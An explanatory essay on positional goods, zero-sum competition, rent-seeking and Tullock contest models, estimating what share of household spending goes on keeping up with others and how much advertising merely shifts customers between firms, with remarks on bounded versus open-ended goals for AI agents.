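# How much economic activity is positional or zero-sum, and what that implies for the goals given to AI agents

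## What do positional, zero-sum and open-ended mean, and how do they differ?

Most economic activity produces something that people want for its own sake, such as food, heating or a cure for an infection. Some activity mainly determines who gets what already exists, or who ranks above whom. If two companies in a lawsuit each hire a better lawyer, for example, their chances of winning stay about the same. Economists have studied such spending as positional competition, zero-sum activity and rent-seeking. These terms overlap but differ in meaning, and the share of a modern economy they describe is disputed. This matters in practice now that firms hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, because a firm that wants to stay ahead of a rival will give its agent a different sort of goal from a firm that wants its invoices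 sent on time.

In the lecture *Capitalism in the age of robots*, Adair Turner (2018), a former chair of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, imagined an economy of 100 farmers who grow 100 units of food. The farmers become twice as productive, so 50 of them can grow the same amount. In the usual story of growth, the other 50 move to factories and make cars and washing machines, and the economy's output doubles. Turner supposed instead that 25 of them become criminals and 25 become police, whom the farmers pay to protect them. Everybody still has an occupation, but people are no better off, because there is no more food per head and nobody enjoys being robbed or paying for protection.

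Each person in the story may be acting sensibly, since the farmers do need police while there are criminals. But the combined work of the criminals and police is wasted, because one group works only to undo what the other does. An activity is zero-sum when it changes who gets a given amount of value without adding to it. The sum is negative once we count the resources the activity uses, which in Turner's economy are the labour of 50 people who could have made something. Usher (1987), in *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency*, divided the social cost of theft into four parts: the thief's labour, the victim's defensive labour, goods broken during the theft, and deadweight loss, which is the value people forgo because theft distorts their choices. Turner's example contains the first two.

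National accounts do not separate zero-sum work from other work. Gross domestic product (GDP) generally excludes crime and counts many public services at what they cost, so it rises in Turner's story, though by less than it would have with factories. The accounts treat lawyers just as arbitrarily. A divorce lawyer's fee enters GDP because a household pays it, while the work of a lawyer inside a company counts as an input to whatever the company sells. Measuring how much of an economy is zero-sum therefore requires looking at what each activity does.

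Turner borrowed the terms "distributive" and "creative" activities from the economist Roger Bootle. He counts as partly distributive the work of tax accountants and the officials who check them, much financial trading and advertising, lobbying, and the think tanks that argue against one another. He did not mean the label as an insult, since he applied it to much of his own career and thought some of these activities admirable. He also stressed that a single activity can be both. A university teaches students, but it also gives them a signal to employers that they were good enough to get in, which is worth less to each student the more students have it. Turner expects automation to increase the distributive share of all work.

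### Positional goods

The term "positional" comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, author of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes the book's definition of the positional economy, which covers aspects of goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce, either absolutely or because society makes them so, or that suffer from crowding as more people use them. A cottage on an empty beach is both scarce and vulnerable to crowding. The rest is the material economy. *On positional consumption and technological innovation* (Bernardino and Araújo, 2010) explains that one person's enjoyment of a material good does not depend on what other people choose, so in principle everybody's satisfaction can keep rising. This is not possible with status, which is relative, so one person's gain is another's loss.

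The economist Robert Frank shifted the emphasis from scarcity to comparison. In his usage, which is now the common one, a positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) describes two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. The second is between four weeks of holiday a year where others have six and two weeks where others have one. Most people say they would take the four weeks. This suggests that housing is more positional than holidays. Because the choices are hypothetical, the answers are better evidence for the ranking of the two goods than for how much people would pay to be ahead.

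That ranking matters because, in Frank's account, the harm comes from relative standing mattering more for some goods than for others. He compares households to two rival nations that divide their budgets between weapons and domestic consumption. Each nation cares more about being behind in weapons than in consumption, so both shift money into weapons and neither is safer. If relative standing mattered equally in both domains, the wish to be ahead in one would offset the fear of falling behind in the other, and there would be no arms race. By the same reasoning, households spend too much on housing and take too little time off.

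Economists call the damage an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) defines a positional externality as one that arises when new purchases change the context in which people judge the goods they already own. If bigger houses fill my street, my house will seem small even though it hasn't changed.

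Frank's critics mostly accept that this happens. According to Bernardino and Araújo, they dispute whether it is large and whether governments should tax it, and some point to a benefit: rich buyers who want to be first pay for the early, expensive versions of things that later become cheap. Whether that benefit exists depends on what people are competing over. Rivalry over how well a car drives can pay for better engineering, while rivalry over its badge only keeps the badge expensive. It is therefore safer to call an attribute of a good positional than to call the whole good positional.

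People can also be caught in positional competition without caring about status. Turner observes that someone with no wish to outrank the neighbours still has to outbid them for a well-placed house, because the supply is limited.

### Rent-seeking

Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture income that already exists, or that a privilege creates, instead of producing more. The idea came from trying to explain why monopoly appeared to cost society so little. In the 1950s economists began to measure that cost, and two estimates for the United States were 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product. The theory of the day counted only the loss from sales that the monopolist's high price prevented. It treated the extra money that customers paid on the remaining sales as a transfer to the monopolist, with no loss to society. Gordon Tullock answered the puzzle in a 1967 article, *The Welfare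 Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, now reprinted in a collection as Tullock (2008). The article begins with Robert Mundell's warning that, unless someone re-examined the tools behind such figures, people would conclude that economics had ceased to be important.

Tullock argued that people spend resources to obtain transfers. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) describes a firm that earns almost nothing under severe competition but would earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals disappeared. If $99 is enough to drive them out, the firm should spend it. Proper accounts would then show a profit of only $1, so the monopoly would look nearly harmless even though $99 of resources had gone into obtaining it. Tullock was thinking mainly of firms that seek government protection, but he also discussed theft because it has the same structure, with thieves spending resources to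 steal and victims spending them on locks. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison 2012) states the general principle that transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

Tullock did not have the term "rent-seeking", which the economist Anne Krueger introduced in 1974. Her paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, studied countries that rationed imports by licence. Licences were valuable because holders could buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic one. Some governments gave them out in proportion to each firm's plant size, so a manager with idle machines could still gain by adding more, even if the total number of licences never changed. Krueger argued that bribes also waste resources as well as transferring money, because the prospect of collecting them leads people to spend years studying, and periods unemployed,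 in pursuit of a government post.

According to her article, most people who seek rents do not think of themselves as doing so, and firms do not specialise in it. Distributors and manufacturers seek rents as part of their ordinary business, so statisticians cannot measure rent-seeking by looking up the turnover of a separate industry.

The three terms so far mean different things. A manager who builds a useless factory to get import licences is rent-seeking, but he may not care how his factory compares with anyone else's as long as he gets the licences. A family that buys a bigger house to match the neighbours has bought a positional good, but it has also paid a builder for a real house.

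### The basic contest

What rivals for a fixed prize will spend is a question with an exact answer, at least in a simple model. A contest is a situation in which each side's chance of winning a prize depends on its effort relative to the others' effort. The standard version is Tullock's, from 1980, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, lays out its properties. A contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everything that all the contestants spend, as in a raffle where each unit of money buys one ticket. If a contestant spends x, its one rival spends y, and the prize is worth V to both, the contestant's expected gain is

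V · x/(x + y) − x.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the rival spends 25. A contestant that also spends 25 has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 50 minus 25, or 25. If it spends only 16, its chance falls to 39 per cent and its expected gain to 23. If it spends 36, its chance rises to 59 per cent, but its expected gain is again 23. Spending 25 is therefore the best reply to a rival that spends 25, and when both do so, neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

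Both contestants would do better if they agreed to spend 5 each. Their chances would still be even, and each could expect to gain 45. The agreement would not last without enforcement, because a contestant whose rival spends 5 does best by spending about 17, which gives a 78 per cent chance of winning and an expected gain of 60.

The general formula takes a few steps. Call the total spending of all contestants X. One more unit of spending raises a contestant's chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it is worth V(X − x)/X² to that contestant. Spending more pays until that value has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. With n identical contestants the total X is nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Rearranged, it gives what each one spends:

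x = V(n − 1)/n².

Dissipation is the share of a contested prize that the contestants together spend trying to win it. By the formula, it equals (n − 1)/n for n contestants, so it approaches the whole prize as n grows. With a prize of 100, two contestants spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while ten spend only 9 each but 90 in total. Each contestant's expected gain is V/n², where V is the prize, so it falls from 25 with two contestants to 1 with ten.

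Corchón gives a fuller version that adds c, the cost of a unit of effort, and ε, which measures how strongly effort affects the outcome, from 0 (a pure lottery) to 1 (the raffle above). Total spending is then εV(n − 1)/n. With ε at one half, two rivals for the prize of 100 spend 12.5 each instead of 25. Total spending does not depend on c, so when effort is cheaper, rivals put in more of it for the same money.

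The number of contestants can also vary. Corchón, following Krueger, lets people choose between the contest and productive work, so they enter until the contest's expected gain falls to what they could earn elsewhere. In the raffle version, entry stops when n equals the square root of the ratio of V to outside earnings. If productive work pays 4, five people compete for the prize of 100 and spend a total of 80. If it pays only 1, ten compete and spend 90. Turner's displaced farmers are like the ten contestants because they have little other work to do.

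Not every contest is wasteful. When contestants value the prize differently, the one who values it more spends more and wins more often, so a contest can give the prize to the person who wants it most. In Corchón's two-player case, that contestant does better with a contest than with a coin toss if they value the prize at more than about 2.4 times what their rival does. Some contests also produce something along the way. Corchón argues that a planner concerned with welfare would stop a fight for a monopoly right but might subsidise a contest in research and development.

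The model also suggests an equal-reduction test for telling the two apart. The test is to consider what would be lost if every side cut its spending by the same proportion. The smaller the loss, the more positional the spending. Under the raffle rule, such a cut changes nobody's chance of winning, because each contestant's share of total spending stays the same. Corchón mentions other rules, under which the absolute gap between the sides counts and an equal cut can shift the odds.

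Frank's 2004 lecture gives an example of positional spending. Some job candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the others feel they must match them, and once everyone has done so, each has the same chance of the job as before. If ten candidates spend 600 each and all cut this to 300, the interviewer sees the same differences between them and hires the same person. Together the candidates save 3,000 and lose only whatever pleasure or comfort the more expensive suits gave them. If everyone's holidays are instead cut from four weeks to two, each person loses two weeks of rest, and other people's losses do not make up for it. Most spending falls somewhere between the suits and the holidays, and it is often hard to tell where.

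### Goals with a ceiling and goals without one

How hard someone will keep pushing for a goal depends on a separate property, whether the goal is open-ended. An open-ended goal has no fixed ceiling, meaning no level of achievement counts as enough. People readily confuse open-ended goals with zero-sum ones, perhaps because arms races are both, but a goal can be either without being the other.

A company that wants to win a particular lawsuit within a budget of a million dollars has a zero-sum goal, since what the company wins the other party loses. The goal is also bounded, because the work ends when the court gives its judgment or the budget is spent.

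In the raffle contest, the cost of effort limits how much a contestant will spend if it weighs that cost against the prize. When a rival spends y on a prize of 100, the best reply is to spend the square root of 100y, minus y. That is never more than 25, and it falls to nothing once the rival spends 100. The limit disappears if the contestant is told to make its chance of winning as high as possible and the cost of effort is ignored. Against a rival who spends 25, spending 100 gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, and spending 1,000 gives about 98 per cent. No amount makes winning certain, so there is always a reason to spend more. The goal has become open-ended, although the prize is still 100.

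The search for better medicines is also open-ended, and it is productive. However good the treatments for a disease become, a better one would be worth having, and the patients who get it do not take it away from anyone. Corchón's model can represent such effort by letting each unit add something to the prize. If each unit costs 1 and adds one half, two rivals for a prize that starts at 100 spend 50 each, twice what they would in the pure contest. If each unit adds nine tenths, they spend 250 each. Once a unit adds as much as it costs, there is no stopping point, and Corchón has to rule the case out by assumption to get an answer. Limitless effort is no great worry in that case, because every unit adds at least as much as it costs.

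The goal of staying ahead of a rival is both zero-sum and open-ended. Only one of two competing firms can lead, and neither can decide in advance how much is enough, because that depends on what the other does next. Keeping up with others is a milder form of this goal. A household that wants a house as large as the local average has a definite target today, but the target rises when the neighbours extend their houses.

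The distinction affects what sort of AI agent a buyer will want. A limited-ambition agent is built to stop, or to use few resources, once it reaches a stated level of success. It suits the lawsuit with a budget, or a bakery that needs 200 loaves by six in the morning. In the search for medicines, it would stop at a treatment that was good enough, without looking for better ones. A firm that wants to stay ahead has more to lose from an agent that stops, because a competitor whose agent carries on will overtake it. Turner thought that lawyers using AI to search precedents might find "literally no limit to how much processing power" they would use. Whether such a law firm would ever buy a limited-ambition agent depends on how much of its work involves winning a particular case and how much involves beating a rival.

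## How much household spending is about keeping up with other people?

The choices Frank describes between houses and between holidays suggest that people mind being behind in some goods more than in others. To estimate how much of a household's budget goes on keeping up, we also need to measure how much people mind for each kind of good, and we need evidence that they spend accordingly. Economists have looked for both in surveys where people choose between imaginary societies, in surveys of which purchases people notice, and in records of what households buy when those around them spend more. Estimates range from 3 per cent of spending to nearly half, depending on the method.

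### Choosing between imaginary societies

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people whether they would rather have more of something than others, or a larger amount that was still less than others had. One question offered $50,000 a year where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. The lower income was preferred by 48 per cent. For holidays, only 20 per cent preferred one week where others had none to two weeks where others had four.

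A single question of this kind shows which world a person prefers but not by how much. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, therefore asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica a series of questions in which being ahead of others meant giving up more each time. The students picked the society in which an imaginary grandchild would be most content, so that their own circumstances would matter less.

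The researchers used the answers to calculate each student's degree of positionality, the fraction of the benefit from the last dollar spent that comes from a better position relative to other people. A person at 0 cares only about the amount they have, and a person at 1 cares only about how it compares with what others have.

In the income questions, society A was always the same. In dollars at the exchange rate of the time, the grandchild earned 1,000 a month there and the average was 1,200. In society B the average was 800, and the grandchild's income there fell from 1,000 in the first question to 667 in the last. In the fourth question it was 817. Alpizar and colleagues assumed that the grandchild's well-being depends on

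x^(1 − γ) · (x/r)^γ,

where x is the grandchild's income, r is the average income and γ is the degree of positionality. If γ is 0, society A is better, because 1,000 is more than 817. If γ is 1, society B is better, because there the grandchild is 2 per cent above the average instead of 17 per cent below it. A student who finds the two equally good must have

γ = ln(1,000/817) / ln(1,200/800) ≈ 0.5.

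A student who chooses B when it offers 817, but A in the next question, where B offers 733, has a γ between 0.5 and 0.75.

The average for income was 0.45, so, based on these answers, a little under half of the benefit of an extra dollar comes from getting ahead of others. For particular goods, the researchers assumed that the grandchild's employer provided the good as a job benefit, so that the rest of the grandchild's spending stayed the same. Housing scored 0.56 and cars 0.55, while holidays and insurance each scored 0.41. If people compare the gap between incomes instead of the ratio, all the figures are slightly lower, at 0.40 for income and about 0.5 for cars and housing.

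The order fits Frank's account, but economists had usually assumed that holidays and insurance were hardly positional. Alpizar and colleagues thought the result made sense, because three weeks of holiday may feel short if everyone else has five, and people may feel less secure if they know that most others are better insured. But they pointed out that a questionnaire makes every good equally visible. In real life people see their neighbours' cars but seldom know what insurance they have, so the survey may exaggerate how much people compare insurance.

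Other surveys have found a larger gap between goods. The Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa* quotes the abstract of a 2007 paper by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who surveyed a random sample of people in Sweden and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not. The post also quotes a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway in which health and safety were among the least positional matters. The ranking therefore does not depend on one group of students.

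The levels of positionality are less reliable. On income, 44 per cent of the Costa Rican students scored below 0.125 and 31 per cent scored 1 or above, so the average of 0.45 describes few of them. Some may have simplified a tedious task by always choosing the higher income or always the higher rank. When the researchers dropped everyone who gave the same answers for all goods, the averages for different goods spread further apart, to 0.60 for cars and 0.38 for holidays. The average also depends on the mix of students, since those studying economics, law and social science were more positional than those studying technology and natural science.

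Results also differ between studies that ask nearly the same thing. A person who was indifferent between the two options in Solnick and Hemenway's holiday question would have a degree of positionality of 0.25, if people care about the gap between their own holiday and other people's. Only 20 per cent of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents were above that point, compared with about half of the students in Costa Rica. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up a real holiday. For these reasons, the surveys are good evidence that cars and houses are more positional than holidays, but weak evidence for any exact figure.

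### What other people notice

For the most part, people can only compare what they can see, so another approach is to measure how visible each kind of spending is. *A Test of Conspicuous Consumption* (Heffetz, 2011) used a 2004 telephone survey of 480 American adults. Interviewers asked them to imagine meeting someone new who lived in a household like their own and spent more than average on a category such as jewellery and watches, and then asked how soon they would notice. The five possible answers ranged from almost immediately to almost never, and the 31 categories together covered nearly all household spending.

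Heffetz averaged the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Cigarettes scored highest at 0.76, followed by cars at 0.72 and clothing at 0.70. Restaurant meals scored 0.61, health care 0.36 and car insurance 0.22, while underwear scored lowest at 0.12. Housing scored only 0.49, slightly below food eaten at home, although it was the most positional good in the Costa Rican survey. One possible reason is that people know their friends' and neighbours' homes but seldom see the homes of people they have just met.

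Heffetz then compared the scores with each category's income elasticity, which is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If people want others to know they are well off, those who get richer should spend more of the extra money on things others will see, so visible goods should have higher elasticities. Visibility predicted up to a third of the variation in elasticities between categories.

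That figure comes from the higher income groups. For the whole population, the scores explained 18 per cent of the variation, as Heffetz reported in a later paper, *Expenditure Visibility and Consumer Behavior* (2018). He repeated the telephone survey in 2014, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. He then added questions about how soon people would notice below-average spending, and whether high or low spending would make a good or bad impression. Together, the four measures explained 73 per cent of the variation.

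The 18 and 73 per cent figures measure how well visibility predicts which categories of spending grow fastest as people get richer, not the share of spending that is for show. Causation could also run the other way, if people learn to notice cars and restaurant meals because richer people buy more of them. Heffetz worked through an example of each direction and left the question open. The high visibility score for cigarettes also shows that people don't always make visible purchases to impress others.

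Jinkins (2014), in *Conspicuous Consumption in the United States and China*, used the same scores to estimate how much people care about looking well off. In his model, a household's well-being is a weighted average of the enjoyment it gets from what it buys and its peers' belief about how well off it is. The peers see only one category of its spending and infer the rest. Jinkins used the fact that Americans of different ages and regions notice slightly different things. If people spend to look well off, each group's budget should lean towards what its own members notice.

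Jinkins estimated that American households from 1981 to 2002 put a weight of 0.027 on peers' beliefs, meaning they valued those beliefs less than 5 per cent as much as direct enjoyment. Even with so small a weight, taxing visible goods could help. When he simulated a 10 per cent tax on cars and returned the revenue to households in proportion to their wealth, all but about 2 in 10,000 households were slightly better off. A similar tax on food eaten at home left 90 per cent of households worse off.

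The estimate probably understates total positional spending. The method relies on differences between groups, so if every group buys expensive cars because all of them notice cars, it counts that spending as a liking for cars. The model also leaves out part of what Frank described, because its households want others to believe they are well off but don't mind when their neighbours get richer.

### What households do when others spend more

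One reader who commented on the Overcoming Bias post took the surveys seriously but wanted to test what people say against what they do. This is hard because neighbours can buy similar cars without influencing each other. They may have chosen the same street because they have similar incomes and tastes, or the local factory may have just raised everyone's wages.

A lottery avoids most of this problem because chance decides who gets richer. Kuhn and colleagues studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery in 2011. Among people who had not taken part, those living next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than the others, as Quintana-Domeque and Turino (2015) report in *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*. These people had won nothing, so the likely cause is something they saw or heard next door.

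The cause need not be rivalry, however. Someone who sees a neighbour's new car may learn that the model is reliable, or that a local dealer has good prices. In that case the neighbour's purchase has helped them, and it would be wrong to count the second car as positional. People may also draw conclusions about the economy from what others buy. *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Beliefs and Undersaving* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2019) models people who see others' spending more easily than their restraint, conclude that times are good, and spend more themselves, without trying to outdo anyone. The model predicts that telling people the truth about how others spend and save would reduce the overspending.

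A neighbour's lottery win gives people no reason to expect a higher salary, so optimism about their own income cannot easily explain the Dutch result. But people may have learned about cars from their neighbours' purchases. A good test would be to look at goods that people learn very little about from a neighbour's purchase.

Whole economies are harder to study than one street, because no lottery decides who lives where. Bertrand and Morse proposed in 2016 that consumption "trickles down", meaning that as high-income American households earned and spent more from the early 1980s, households below them responded by spending a larger share of their own income. Ferrer, Gonzalez and Nesterova (2025), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Visible Inequality*, objected that Bertrand and Morse relied on differences between states, where rising house prices or a change in taxes could have affected inequality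 and spending at the same time. They also objected to measuring inequality by current income, because people plan their spending around what they expect to earn over many years.

Ferrer and colleagues instead measured inequality in visible spending, which they defined as clothing, personal care, vehicles and food away from home. They grouped American households by region and age (25 to 44 or 45 to 64) and tested whether households spent more after the gap between the biggest and smallest visible spenders in their group widened. They used each household's other spending to estimate its long-run income, and they controlled for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

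Ferrer and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2018, a typical within-year increase in visible inequality in a household's group raised the household's visible spending by about 2 per cent and its total spending by 0.7 per cent. Among households with the same total spending, those in groups with more visible inequality spent less on things others do not see. General optimism about the future would not by itself cause that shift. When the researchers used inequality in current income instead, the estimated effect on total spending was negative but too imprecise to be informative.

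One estimate is that households might have spent up to 25 per cent less in total if they had ignored what others in their group were spending. This assumes that the model is right. It is also an extrapolation, because the gap usually changed by about 4 per cent in a year, while the estimate describes what would happen if the gap had no influence at all.

There are other reasons to treat the 25 per cent as a ceiling. Ferrer and colleagues found no comparable effect before the recession of 2007 to 2009. They suggest that low interest rates and social media may explain the change, but they had no data on who used social media. In a second survey, which followed the same households over time, the effect stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant once they compared each household only with itself. The effect on total spending disappeared when they left food away from home out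 of the measure of other people's spending. They think people photograph restaurant meals to show that they can afford them. But people also learn about restaurants from their friends, so learning and rivalry are hardest to tell apart in this category.

### From the evidence to a share of spending

The surveys and spending records can be combined into a rough estimate by multiplying the share of the budget spent on each type of good by its degree of positionality. This follows the equal-reduction test. With the Costa Rican figure of 0.55 for cars, a person who spends 1 per cent less on a car loses 55 per cent less well-being if everyone else also spends 1 per cent less, because nobody falls behind.

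In Ferrer and colleagues' data, visible goods (clothing, personal care, vehicles and food away from home) make up about 22 per cent of household spending, and housing about 29 per cent. The remaining 49 per cent includes food at home, health care and insurance. The table applies the score for cars to all visible goods and the score for holidays and insurance to the remaining 49 per cent. Quintana-Domeque and Turino use a narrower definition of visible goods from a 2009 study by Charles, Hurst and Roussanov, which includes only clothing, jewellery and cars and covers 12 per cent of spending.

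| Spending that counts as partly positional | Calculation | Positional share of all household spending |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, jewellery and cars | 12% × 0.55 | 7% |
| Clothing, personal care, vehicles and food away from home | 22% × 0.55 | 12% |
| The same four categories and housing | 12% + (29% × 0.56) | 28% |
| Everything | 28% + (49% × 0.41) | 48% |

The last row is close to the 0.45 that the students gave for income as a whole. It should be, because Alpizar and colleagues prove that the score for income is an average of the scores for all the goods people buy with it, weighted by how they would spend an extra dollar. But the 48 per cent is only right if people compare insurance policies and electricity bills as closely as they compared holidays on the questionnaire. That is very unlikely, because few of Heffetz's respondents would notice such spending. At the low end, Jinkins's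 weight of 0.027 would give about 3 per cent, but it leaves out the discomfort of falling behind.

A reasonable range is therefore 7 to 28 per cent of household spending. Ferrer and colleagues' estimate of 25 per cent is close to the top of this range but does not confirm it, because they estimated how far spending would fall if people stopped responding to others. If people did not care about rank, they might still buy much the same things but get less satisfaction from them.

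Housing accounts for most of the width of the range, adding 16 percentage points. Ferrer and colleagues left it out of their visible category because they doubted that concern about rank was the main reason for what people spend on it. Young people, for example, may face different mortgage terms from older people and so spend differently. The surveys, however, put housing at the top. Both could be right if people care a great deal how their home compares with others but have little freedom to act on it because rents and mortgages take so much of their income.

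The range also depends on applying a figure for the last dollar spent to all the dollars before it. The first few thousand dollars a family spends on a car buy a way to get to work, and comparison with the neighbours probably matters more for the leather seats. The share is therefore a better guide to what would happen if everyone cut back a little than if they cut back by half. Ferrer and colleagues also left the top 5 per cent of earners out of the budget shares, and those earners may well spend more on rank than other people do.

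A positional share of 12 per cent would not mean that households spend 12 per cent too much on visible goods, because, as in Frank's arms race, people move money towards cars only if rank matters more for cars than for the alternatives. Quintana-Domeque and Turino show in a theoretical model that when people compare themselves with others only on visible goods, the market's mix of goods always differs from the one that would be best for everyone. In the simplest case, households buy too many visible goods and too few other goods.

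Alpizar and colleagues calculated the tax that would correct this. It equals the difference between a good's score and the score for leisure (here, holidays), divided by 1 minus the good's score. For cars this is (0.55 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.55), or 31 per cent of the price, and for housing it is 34 per cent. If holidays had scored zero, as economists had usually assumed, the tax on cars would be 122 per cent. So if the score for holidays is mostly a product of the questionnaire, households are misallocating far more money than the 31 per cent implies.

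Not all positional spending uses up resources, either. When families outbid each other for a house near a good school, much of the extra money goes to whoever sells the land and uses no extra labour or materials, though an expensive kitchen does need both. Housing accounts for more than half of the 28 per cent at the top of the range, so the share of labour and materials that goes into keeping up is probably well below 28 per cent.

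## How much advertising only moves customers from one firm to another?

Firms compete for households' money partly through advertising, and some of this spending may cancel out, like the job candidates' suits in Frank's example. *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), from WPP Media, which buys advertising space for brands, puts worldwide advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion in 2026, excluding American political advertising. The research firm WARC expects $1.34 trillion, according to invidis' *Market Research* (2026), and the consultancy Madison and Wall expects $1.42 trillion, according to EMARKETER's *Global ad spending ticks up as AI drives growth* (2026). Sostav's *Dentsu повысила прогноз роста мирового рекламного рынка до 6,5%* (2026) reports that the agency group Dentsu forecasts $1.16 trillion for 2027 after growth of 6.3 per cent, which implies about $1.09 trillion for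 2026.

Advertising revenue is about 1 per cent of world GDP, which is roughly $125 trillion, and the share ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent across the four forecasts. The United States accounts for 40 per cent of the revenue, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year* (2026). That is about $520 billion, or 1.6 per cent of American GDP. These totals cover what sellers of advertising space receive, so they leave out most of the cost of firms' own marketing staff.

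WPP Media calculates that advertising's share of global GDP is the highest since its records began in 1999. Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) explains that advertising grew at about the same rate as the economy for decades, but has grown faster since the pandemic. Brands now see steady advertising as essential to staying competitive, especially as AI makes it easier for start-ups and foreign firms to enter their markets. This looks like a contest, and in Corchón's model cheaper effort does not reduce what rivals spend, so using AI agents to run campaigns may not reduce spending even if it makes them cheaper. But Axios also notes that millions of small businesses can now afford to advertise, and many of them may be telling customers something new. The totals alone don't show whether the growth is mostly in advertising that informs customers or in advertising that only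 moves them between firms.

### Constructive and combative advertising

In *Industry and Trade* (1919), the economist Alfred Marshall distinguished constructive advertising, which tells people about opportunities to buy or sell that they may want to use, from combative advertising, which repeats a brand's name until buyers choose it over a rival's. Marshall thought modern business did far too much combative advertising.

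*The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, Kyle Bagwell's 2007 survey, describes three views that later economists developed of how advertising works. In the persuasive view, which Joan Robinson and Nicholas Kaldor helped to develop, advertising changes what people want and makes them loyal to a brand. Firms can then charge more, because loyal customers are less likely to leave when the price rises. In the informative view, associated with George Stigler, buyers don't know who sells what, or at what price, and finding out takes time. Advertising saves them some of that time and makes sellers compete harder on price. Phillip Nelson added that even an advertisement with no facts in it can be informative, because a firm would hardly pay to attract people to a product they would buy only once.

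In the third view, called the complementary view, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated advertising as something people consume along with the product. A running shoe may be more enjoyable to wear because of the athletes in its advertisements. If so, the buyer benefits from the advertising even though it neither informs them nor changes their tastes. But when the enjoyment comes from prestige, the advertising has only made the shoe more positional, and other people's shoes look worse as a result.

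These views lead to different judgements about the same sale. If an advertisement moves a customer from one firm to another, the firms' gain and loss may cancel out, but the customer may have found a lower price or a better product. Economists use the term "business stealing" for sales or profit that a firm gains because a rival loses them, which also happens when firms enter a market or invent something. Advertising is combative when it steals business without informing buyers or enlarging the market, so the share of advertising-driven sales taken from rivals is an upper limit on the combative share.

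### Two firms and 1,000 customers

Suppose two firms together sell mattresses to 1,000 customers a year and make $100 on each sale. If neither advertises, each sells 500 and earns $50,000. If only one runs a $15,000 advertising campaign, it gets 70 per cent of the customers. If both do, the campaigns offset each other and each firm gets 500 customers again.

When only one firm advertises, it earns $55,000 ($70,000 minus $15,000 for advertising) and its rival earns $30,000. Each firm is better off advertising whatever the other does, so both advertise. Their market shares stay at 50 per cent, and each earns $35,000 instead of the $50,000 it would earn if neither advertised. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

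Now suppose that each campaign also persuades 200 people to buy a mattress who otherwise would not have, and that these buyers split between the firms in the same way as the rest. With two campaigns the market grows to 1,400 customers, each firm sells 700, and each earns $55,000 after paying for its campaign, more than it would without advertising. In the third row of the table, campaigns only enlarge the market, and the firms always share all the customers equally.

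| What each $15,000 campaign does | Neither firm advertises | Only one advertises (advertiser, rival) | Both advertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes customers from the rival | $50,000 each | $55,000, $30,000 | $35,000 each |
| Takes customers from the rival and adds 200 new ones | $50,000 each | $69,000, $36,000 | $55,000 each |
| Adds 200 new customers, shared equally | $50,000 each | $45,000, $60,000 | $55,000 each |

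In the third case, both firms would earn more if both advertised, but neither does because half of the new customers would go to the rival. Firms then advertise too little rather than too much.

The second case contains both kinds of effect. If one firm stopped its campaign while the other continued, its sales would fall from 700 to 360. Of the 340 lost sales, 140 would go to the rival and 200 would disappear, so business stealing accounts for 41 per cent of the sales the campaign brings in. The share is 100 per cent in the first case and zero in the third. To measure it in a real market, researchers need to know how a firm's advertising affects its rivals' sales, and firms don't usually disclose that information.

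### Rivals on the search page

Search engines are a good place to look for advertising that takes customers from rivals, because a firm can pay to appear when someone searches for a competitor's name. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (Simonov and Hill, 2018) studied searches for 1,459 popular brands on Bing during several months of 2017. On a small fraction of searches, Bing randomly changed the number and order of the advertisements at the top of the page, so rivals sometimes appeared above a brand that would normally have come first.

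The published version of *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* reports that rivals took 1 to 2 per cent of the traffic from searches for a brand when the brand's own advertisement was at the top, and 6 to 15 per cent when it was not. A brand thus has good reason to advertise to people who are already looking for it. *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, which covers an earlier set of experiments on Bing, put the loss at 18 to 42 per cent for brands that faced rivals but chose not to advertise. Those brands may differ from brands that do advertise, so the first paper's randomised comparison is more reliable.

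The defence is expensive because most people who click on a brand's advertisement would have reached its site through the free link below. Simonov and Hill quote an average price of $0.23 a click, but a cost of $0.60 to $1.03 for each click the brand would not otherwise have had. These figures imply that only 22 to 38 per cent of the clicks were extra.

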